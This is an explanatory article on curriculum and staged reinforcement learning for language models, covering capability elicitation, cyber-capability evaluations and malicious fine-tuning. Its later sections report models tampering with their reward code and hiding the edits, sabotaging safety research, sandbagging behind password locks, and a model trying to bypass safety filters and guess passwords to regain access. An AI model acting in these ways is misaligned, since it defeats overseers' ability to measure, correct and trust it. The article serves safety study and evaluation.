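In the reinforcement-learning version, the starting model has to succeed sometimes on blocks of length *B*, but it doesn't have to succeed on the whole problem. If the ten-step task were a semiautomaton, the model would get a two-step block right 9% of the time. Its coverage number would be about 11 for each block, compared with 170,000 for the full task. Rajaraman and colleagues call the result coverage expansion, because combining solutions to blocks eventually gives the model a reasonable chance of solving the full problem.

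This requires more than a check on the final answer. The learner must be able to guess the state after any part of the problem and have a verifier check the guess. Many real tasks have no such verifier. Using one also means that the comparison with standard reinforcement learning at full length changes both the feedback and the training method, so some of the gain could come from checking intermediate states, as it would with a reward for each correct step.

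The proof also assumes a deterministic rule and a state that summarises everything relevant. It mainly compares the method with learning from full-length problems, rather than from a random mixture of short and long ones, so it does not establish whether blocks need to be chosen adaptively. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives a related analysis, based on coverage, in which each stage uses a longer opening section of the target reasoning path.

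### Limits for large pretrained models

The theorems describe how the required work grows, often without useful constants, so they cannot predict how long a particular training run will take. Ignoring constants, Cornacchia and Mossel's *d*³*k*⁸ bound gives about 390 billion computations for five relevant bits out of 100, while exhaustive search has only 75 million sets to try. The bound becomes useful as *k* grows, but at this size it does not show that a curriculum is faster than exhaustive search, even though biased examples make the relevant bits easy to find.

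The lower bound for mixed parity data also requires initial weights that treat all input positions alike, whereas a pretrained language model starts with weights already trained on a vast range of text. Its pretraining may have included the easier tasks that a curriculum would otherwise supply. It may also have learned a different method, such as Gaussian elimination, which it could work through in writing to find a hidden parity from examples in its prompt, without any gradient updates.

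Many real tasks, unlike parity, have partial solutions that do better than chance, so a proof that direct training fails on parity does not show that it will fail on them. The positive results for staged learning are also limited, because they depend on knowing which examples are easy, which functions build on one another or where a long problem can be divided. For a difficult mathematical proof or an open-ended programming project, finding suitable intermediate tasks may be most of the work.

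## What success or failure in training shows about a model

The theorems specify what a learner can do at the start, but nobody knows this for a pretrained language model. When staged training succeeds, it may have taught the model something new or brought out an ability the model already had (elicitation). When training fails, the model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but the training did not bring it out.

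### The case that training adds little

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR-trained models with their base models, giving both many attempts at each problem. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern.

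Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problems that its base model could not solve. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts each was given.

They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives each token of a text a high probability. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more likely answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. In a 1,000-token solution, one crucial token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. A solution can therefore have ordinary perplexity even if it contains a step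 that the base model would almost never take.

The developers of ProRL, the method that keeps resetting the reference model, replied that earlier runs were too short and too narrow to show new abilities. Four of them then joined a larger test, reported in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared the second version of the ProRL model with the 1.5-billion-parameter model it started from on 3,404 questions, with 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each of the others. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight of the study's comparisons, which covered models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

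Their results on separate puzzles show how much the answer depends on the number of attempts:

| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt (%) | ProRL, 1 attempt (%) | Largest number of attempts | Base (%) | ProRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Hard graph colouring | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
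| Counting animals' legs | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |

On the 20-point graphs, the base model almost never solved a puzzle in one attempt, but after ProRL training it usually did. For anyone using the model, that is a new ability. But the base model could solve most of the same puzzles given thousands of attempts, so Yue and colleagues' description also fits. The dispute is partly about definitions. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so the base model could in principle have written nearly any solution. Wu and colleagues therefore define a question as accessible only if the model's success rate on it exceeds a chosen threshold. Whether training has added an ability then depends on the threshold.

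### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random every time would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly be right at least once in 8,192. Real models do not guess on every attempt, but if one attempt in ten ended in a random guess, 8,192 attempts would still include a correct guess 56% of the time. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems with 8,192 attempts per problem and the first version of ProRL solved 25, which is weak evidence of which model can reason its way to more answers.

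Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by RLVR, and sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem from each. When they checked only the answers, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When they also checked the reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The gap was small on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

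Wen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. They had it check every solution several times and read some of its hardest judgments themselves. It may still have rejected sound but untidy solutions, which would lower the base model's score. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found that the base model's rare successes were mostly genuine. They read its correct answers to 25 primary-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and 24 of the problems had at least one properly reasoned solution. On AIME 2024, five out of six problems did. These samples are too small to be conclusive.

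A program is much harder to get right by luck than an AIME answer, because it has to pass every test. On one set of programming problems, ProRL still gained only 10 problems and lost 21, with 2,048 attempts at each problem. Guessing cannot easily explain this result, though it may explain much of the base models' recovery on AIME.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more common, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose the model reasons correctly in a share *c* of its attempts, and gets the right answer with probability α when it does and β when it does not. In a large group with a reward spread of σ, the average advantage of a correctly reasoned attempt is

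(1 − *c*)(α − β) ÷ σ

This is positive whenever α is greater than β. But the theorem describes reasoning that the model already samples. If *c* is zero, there is no correct attempt to reinforce, so the result is compatible with the view that training only amplifies abilities the model already has.

### Gains hidden by losses

Pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses more old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training makes this likely. If a model succeeds once in eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More practice on the problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers the model samples, on this problem and on others.

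Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During the run, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

They then trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO would produce no update on these groups, but this set-up gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so training made the failed answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. Penalising failures doesn't show the model how to reach a solution, so this probably works only when a solution is already fairly close. A refined version raised pass@256 on AIME 2025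 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, and by at most 0.4 points on the other three benchmarks.

Rewarding correct answers does not have to lower pass@*k*. Wu and colleagues prove that if training multiplied the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, pass@*k* could not fall for any *k*. Real training uses only a few samples per problem and changes parameters that all the problems share, so it can make one solution more likely at the expense of others.

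Chance also produces apparent gains and losses. If two identical models each make 1,000 attempts at a question with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, there is about a 23% chance that only the first succeeds and the same chance that only the second does. A gain on a single question is therefore weak evidence of improvement, though chance alone would not produce 175 losses against 48 gains. Selecting questions that a model has already failed creates a similar problem. A model with a 0.3% success rate on a question has a 46% chance of failing all of 256 attempts, and if it does, it still has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 without any training.

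### Where new solutions are more likely

Whether RLVR adds abilities seems to depend on the task and on how close the model already is to solving it. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved and suggests that training may unlock new behaviour near the limit of a model's competence.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of texts. Reinforcement learning did not widen the range of pure reasoning problems the model could solve. On questions where the model needed the result of one search to choose the next, reinforcement learning added a net four solvable problems, while SFT on the same training problems lost four. The paper still attributes the gain to reweighting, because the base model already used the necessary strategies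 occasionally. Wu and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. With 256 attempts per problem, SFT kept or widened the range of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. However, only SFT had worked solutions to learn from.

The clearest case for a new ability is still the Manufactoria experiment, where staged rewards raised a model's success rate from zero to nearly 100% in a programming language invented for the test. Sun and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing skills when the tasks are easier or the training set-up is weaker, and produces new ones only when the task, the rewards and the data are right.

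### What zero successes can prove

The evidence that the Manufactoria model could not solve the puzzles beforehand was that it had failed 128 times on each. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, it fails *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

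For 128 attempts the limit is 2.3%. A model with that success rate would be well within reach of direct training, since about three in ten groups of 16 attempts would contain a success.

The test had 100 puzzles, so the model failed 12,800 times. If its success rate was the same on every puzzle, the upper limit on that rate falls to about 0.02%. If the rates differed, 0.02% limits only their average, and the model could still have had a 2.3% chance on one puzzle and none on the others. Even at a rate of 0.02%, a direct run would have produced a success about once every six steps, because each step used 768 programs.

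Ruling out rarer successes soon becomes impractical. Even after 8,192 failures in a row, a model's success rate could still be as high as about 0.04%. Showing that the rate is below about 6 in a million, the rate for the ten-step task, would take roughly 500,000 failures in a row. "The model could not do it" therefore always means "the model did not do it within this number of attempts, with this prompt and these sampling settings".

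The apparent gain from training can also depend on how answers are checked. Wu and colleagues had to clean up many of the base model's puzzle answers, for example by converting fractions into the expected notation, before they could score them fairly. Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any box in the response raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. Under a stricter rule, a model that had only learned where to put its answer could have seemed to have learned mathematics.

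### Controls for a claim about staging

Suppose a staged run succeeds where a direct run failed. The stages may be the reason, but the two runs usually differ in other ways too. Each of these controls tests a different rival explanation:

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Equal compute for both runs | The staged run had more attempts or more updates |
| A longer direct run | Direct training would have succeeded later |
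| The same easy tasks in random order | The tasks helped, but their order did not |
| The same teacher solutions without stages | The model learned from the teacher |
| A larger model trained directly | Direct training failed only because the model was too small |

A comparison at equal compute has to include the compute used to prepare the stages. Cai and colleagues' boundary-aware training, for example, samples 768 answers to every problem in each round to find out how hard the problem is. A comparison at equal training steps would leave that sampling out.

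A longer direct run matters most when success comes suddenly. The Manufactoria run would have counted as a failure if it had been stopped 400 steps after the switch to the binary reward. A direct run should be given at least as long to succeed, and preferably be repeated several times, because a few early successes can determine whether training succeeds.

The control with easy tasks in random order has already changed the conclusions of this research, since Mordig and colleagues found that no order was consistently better than random sampling. Fewer studies use the control with teacher solutions. The AdaBack experiments included it, but Cai and colleagues' experiments did not.

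Huang and colleagues' smaller model never learned 5-digit multiplication through direct training, but a newer model with more than twice as many parameters did. A developer who trains larger models may therefore reach the ability without planning any stages, though staging may still take fewer resources with the small model.

None of the language model studies covered here ran all five controls. Running all five takes a lot of compute, and the right ones depend on the claim. Showing that staging works requires only a fair comparison with direct training. The claim that staging gives a model something no direct run could is much stronger, and experiments can support it only up to the longest run and the largest number of attempts tried.

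### Failure when the ability is there

A failed direct run shows even less about what a model can do. It may have failed because no rollout earned a reward, because the model learned a shortcut instead, or because the learning rate was wrong. The Manufactoria model failed under direct training and then mastered the same puzzles with no change to its size or design, so its earlier failure did not mean the puzzles were beyond its ability.

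That example cannot show how often training misses an ability the model already has, because nobody knew in advance what the model could do. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training capable models to answer normally when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

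A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden ability fully through SFT. So few examples could hardly have taught the models to program or do mathematics, so the training must mainly have stopped them from imitating the weaker model. Training on one hidden ability often recovered others too, even some locked with a different password.

Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. When the researchers could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked, but it requires the locked model to succeed occasionally. If the lock lowers the success rate to 1 in 100,000, only about one in 6,250 groups of 16 answers contains a success, and the ability is nearly as hard to reach as one the model never had. This limit matters because good demonstrations are hardest to get for tasks that people cannot do well themselves.

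Later experiments made the hidden abilities harder to find. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues built models with a more robust lock, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Better prompts recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another team tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models' full ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement after training did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

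The number of examples needed therefore helps show whether training elicited an ability or taught it. If one demonstration is enough, that suggests elicitation. The Manufactoria model wrote about 350,000 programs between the change of reward and the jump in its success rate, which looks more like learning, although reinforcement learning usually needs far more attempts than SFT needs examples. The number of examples is also a less reliable guide for natural abilities than for locked ones. Researchers lock an ability with a short period of training, which another short period may easily undo, whereas an ability that a model never learned to use may take more training to elicit or may exist only in parts.

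## Whether staged training could bring out dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if a model used it without authorisation. Staged training raised one model's score on the Manufactoria puzzles from zero to nearly 100%, and similar training might give a model a dangerous capability that it showed no sign of beforehand. Most of the public evidence on this concerns cyberattacks.

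A model's ability to do something harmful is separate from its tendency to do it. One model may be able to break into a network but do so only when a user tells it to. Another may often try to get round rules but rarely have the skill to succeed. Training can change the ability, the tendency or both.

### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about ability goes like this:

1. Some dangerous abilities are chains of ordinary skills, each of which has harmless uses.
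2. Direct training on the whole chain may never produce a success, so a model can fail at the whole while being good at many of the parts.
3. Ordinary training rewards many of those parts, because they are also useful for programming, research and office work.
4. The whole ability may therefore appear without anyone planning it, once the parts are reliable enough, or someone may bring it out on purpose by training the missing parts.

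Any of these steps could fail. For example, a dangerous ability might depend on rare knowledge instead of ordinary skills, or the parts might not combine.

### A cyberattack as a chain of skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for the model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Much of the work, such as reading code, running programs and interpreting error messages, is also part of a system administrator's job.

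The overlap between defence and attack is especially large in cybersecurity. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at the model's developer, Anthropic, report that the improvements that made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the model's ability, in internal tests, to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and join those blocks into a complete one.

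The first step of the argument therefore fits cyberattacks well. It fits biological weapons less well, because many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Some of the relevant skills are also physical, and a program cannot check the result of a laboratory experiment in seconds.

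The length of the chain makes the second step plausible. A model that got each of 32 steps right 80% of the time, and could not retry, would complete the attack about once in 1,260 attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed about one time in five. Real attempts are easier than this, because a model can retry a step until it runs out of tokens.

### What a pass/fail score hides

AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, so the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had failed all ten of its attempts.

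Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps, while Mythos Preview completed 22. Opus 4.6 never completed the whole attack, so a pass/fail score gives it zero, the same as a model that cannot take the first step.

Ten attempts per model are also too few for a reliable pass/fail comparison. If the two models were equally good and 3 of the 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

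The step counts are also a hint that a few steps may be much harder than the others and stop most attempts. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 steps would mean a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 would mean about 97.6%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would complete the attack 22% of the time and Mythos Preview 46% of the time. Both did worse than that, though this could be chance.

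Step counts can also mislead, because models can rank differently by their best attempt than by their average. A newer range, Doing Life, resembles The Last Ones but has some basic defences. No model that AISI has tested has completed it, so all of them score zero on a pass/fail measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reproduces AISI's results. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, one step further than Mythos Preview or the later Claude Mythos 5, but it completed fewer steps on average than either.

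An attack may also fail before it tests the skill the evaluators want to measure. AISI built a third range, Cooling Tower, around industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in the April tests, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic's own tests show the gap between partial and full success even more clearly. ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It divides the work into 16 checkpoints, from reaching the flawed code to making the browser run the attacker's program. In the Firefox test, a model has 250 attempts to turn known crashes in an old version of that browser into working exploits.

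| Model | ExploitBench: average checkpoints (of 16) | ExploitBench: complete exploits | Firefox: at least partial success (%) | Firefox: complete exploits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 | 68.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 | 87.2 | 52.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 | 90.0 | 88.4 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the average number of checkpoints nearly doubled, while complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. As in the ten-step task, moderate progress on the parts led to a sudden jump in full successes.

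The Firefox results show why evaluators need both measures. Opus 5 made at least partial progress almost as often as Mythos 5, but it turned only 60% of its partial successes into complete exploits, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would look nearly equal on partial scores alone. Evaluators who counted only complete exploits would miss how often Opus 4.8 got partway.

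### Skills that nobody set out to train

The third step of the argument is that ordinary training supplies the component skills, and Anthropic's account supports it. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have its cyber skills, and that these skills followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working autonomously. In an earlier version of the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

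Anthropic similarly says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and it thinks any skill the model has at them probably comes from general improvements. It gives the same explanation for the much weaker Sonnet 5. According to Quartz (2026), the company withheld cyber-focused training from both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and Opus 5 still did better. An early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts.

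These are a developer's statements about its own models, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. A model that was "not deliberately trained" in a skill could still have had a great deal of relevant practice. Its original training text includes books and discussions about computer security, and ordinary programming work includes fixing security flaws. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one with such material and one without, and compare their skills. Anthropic compared successive models, which probably differ in many other ways.

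Even if the skills came from general training, the model may have learned to combine them from harmless projects, rather than combining them without any training to do so. A model that learns to carry out long programming projects also learns to plan, use one result in the next step and recover from mistakes, all of which an attack requires. These projects would then have played the same role as string functions did for Countdown in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. That would make the third step stronger than it first appears, because ordinary training would reward combining skills as well as the skills themselves.

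A developer's choice of training tasks still matters. According to ITPro, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing cyber skills while training Claude Opus 4.7. But leaving out security tasks has not been enough to stop these skills from growing. Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so leaving those tasks out may have slowed the growth, but we can't tell without knowing how Mythos 5's training differed.

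### When the parts do not combine

Cybersecurity also provides some of the best evidence against the argument. In March 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The model had many of the necessary skills, but when it tried to combine them into a working exploit on its own, its success rate was close to zero.

Opus 5 has a milder form of the same gap. In another of Anthropic's tests, OSS-Fuzz, a model has to find a new vulnerability in widely used software and develop it as far as it can. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 produced only 4 complete exploits to Mythos 5's 13.

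The ability to combine skills also varies by degree and by task. CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, measures whether a model can coordinate the stages of an attack, choose between possible routes and recover when something goes wrong. Opus 4.8 completed 24.4% of its challenges, Opus 5 33.7% and Mythos 5 47.0%. Opus 4.8 was therefore not far behind Opus 5 at coordinating an attack, but it produced only 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 99 for Opus 5. According to a note in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a newer model, each lab's scores come from different tasks, so these figures can only be used to compare Anthropic's own models.

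*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models learned the component skills of steganographic reasoning far more readily than their combination, except in one especially convenient setting. This fits OMEGA's results in mathematics.

Any of these gaps could close. Anthropic reported Opus 4.6's near-zero success rate only a month before it announced Mythos Preview. One model's weakness in combining skills is therefore a poor reason to expect the next model to be safe, though it does show that good scores on individual skills are not enough to predict success on the full task.

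Two further obstacles to deliberate staging are finding intermediate tasks that teach the right method, as with the star graphs, and checking the results automatically. Results in some parts of cybersecurity are unusually easy to check. Carlini and colleagues note that existing tools can reliably tell real memory errors from false reports, which is one reason they concentrated on these errors.

Other parts are much harder to check. An attacker has to choose a target, get into its network and avoid being noticed by the people defending it. AISI's ranges leave most of this out. The model starts with a goal and access to the network, nobody responds to what it does, and it isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but not that it could attack well-defended ones. A model trained only on ranges like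 these might have picked up habits that would quickly get it detected on a defended network.

These obstacles limit deliberate training more than they limit unplanned progress. A developer that trains a model on a huge range of ordinary tasks does not need to know which of them will be useful steps towards an attack.

### An attempt to bring out the worst on purpose

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train it further, so testing only the released version would miss capabilities an attacker could add. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways to modify the model, including fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release, a method they call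 malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

They first removed the model's habit of refusing harmful requests by rewarding it for complying. To increase its cyber ability, they then trained it by reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the player must find a hidden piece of text. Some of these were at high-school or university level, and others had no level. They kept the professional challenges for the final test.

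Wallace and colleagues trained the model directly on tasks that it could often already solve, then tested whether the gains carried over to harder ones. This resembles a task curriculum, but they describe no easy-to-hard order, staged reward or scaffolding in the training.

They carried over very little. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. On five cyber ranges, every model tested scored 0% unless it received hints. The team also had the model imitate a stronger model's successful solutions and choose the best of several next actions. Neither addition raised the model's scores by more than four percentage points.

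Most of the model's mistakes had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools, overlooked hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. It had already had extensive general training in this kind of work, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a small amount of cyber training added little. If the model's weakest skills are general ones, general training is also most likely to improve them. That would fit Anthropic's later experience with Mythos Preview, although the two companies used different models, tasks and training.

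In biology, the same approach produced larger gains. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser, neither of which helped on the cyber tasks. The model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though some of its training targeted that weakness. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach the company's High threshold in either area. OpenAI defines that threshold as a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm.

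The conclusion was reasonable for the attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined and the methods they tried, but they acknowledge that other methods might have brought out more capability. Their training set was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, with no real examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities, for instance. The tools they gave the model were also basic, and more pretraining might have added missing knowledge. The experiment did not test staged training either, so its result is only a lower limit on what fine-tuning could achieve with gpt-oss.

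### How and when to test

Developers use safety frameworks to decide which capabilities need extra precautions. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic regularly tests its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishes the results. It generally tests several snapshots of a model saved at different points in training, and bases its decision on both the release version and the trend across earlier snapshots. The evidence comes from automated tests, tests by outside experts and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Anthropic may skip some of the most laborious tests for models that are no more capable than earlier ones.

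Testing more than once matters if staged training can produce sudden gains. A single test shortly before the jump in the Manufactoria experiment would have shown that the model almost always failed.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier version the month before. That rise could easily be chance, but the later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that a notable jump in capability can happen without a new release.

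Test conditions can also hide an ability. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance kept improving up to the 100-million-token limit, and expected further gains beyond that. On ExploitBench, Anthropic told Opus 5 to keep going whenever it stopped early without a complete exploit, which raised its average from 9.62 to 10.14 checkpoints. The gain was small but required no training, and giving up too soon was one of the problems that Wallace and colleagues had found in gpt-oss.

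Safeguards can also make a capable model look incapable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are configurations of one model, and that Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from carrying out certain high-risk tasks. Testing Fable with those safeguards on would measure how well they work, but could reveal little about the model's underlying ability. Anthropic therefore turned its safeguards off when it tested Opus 5's cyber capabilities.

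The case for testing with staged training is strongest before an open-weight release. Once the parameters are public, other people can keep trying new training methods indefinitely, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if one of them brings out a dangerous capability. A developer that keeps its parameters private can control who trains the model further, so its main concern is what its own next stage of training will bring out.

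### Teaching a tendency in stages

The best-known experiment that used a curriculum to bring out dangerous behaviour tested a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the trainer measures success, without learning the intended behaviour. In reward tampering, the model changes the reward mechanism itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists several closely related ideas, including reward tampering and specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but not their purpose.

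In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with minor forms of cheating. In the first task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later task, it could do so by altering a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. They then tested the model on a final task that it had not been trained on, in which it could edit what looked like the code that calculated its own reward.

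The trained model occasionally rewrote its reward and sometimes also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A control model that had not been through the earlier tasks did not tamper. Training the first model not to cheat on the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

The final task required little more than editing a file, which the control model could presumably do just as well. The curriculum therefore made the model more inclined to cheat, but there is no reason to think it made the model more capable of cheating. The researchers had also designed the sequence so that every stage rewarded cheating. The experiment shows that a tendency can spread from minor cheating to something more serious, but it cannot show how often ordinary training would have that effect.

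A November 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic was closer to ordinary training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training that were vulnerable to this cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code in a safety research project. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks with tools.

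This experiment had no sequence of increasingly serious cheating, so a tendency can spread without stages. How the model understood its cheating seemed to matter more. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the behaviour largely stopped spreading to other situations.

Learning to cheat does not always lead to such a wide range of bad behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model from the o3-mini family learned to cheat on the tests that check whether a program works. The model became more deceptive about its use of tools as training continued, while a comparison model became less so. But both scored 0% on the paper's main test for broader bad behaviour. The result may depend on the model, how it learned to cheat and which behaviours the researchers tested.

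A model can have strong cyber skills and still rarely take unauthorised actions, as Opus 5 does. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic found that it occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to get into a service improperly. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses in total. In one case, an intermediate version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that the attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task and did not indicate a significant risk. Guessing a password takes almost no skill, but a model with the same tendency could do far more damage if it could also write exploits.
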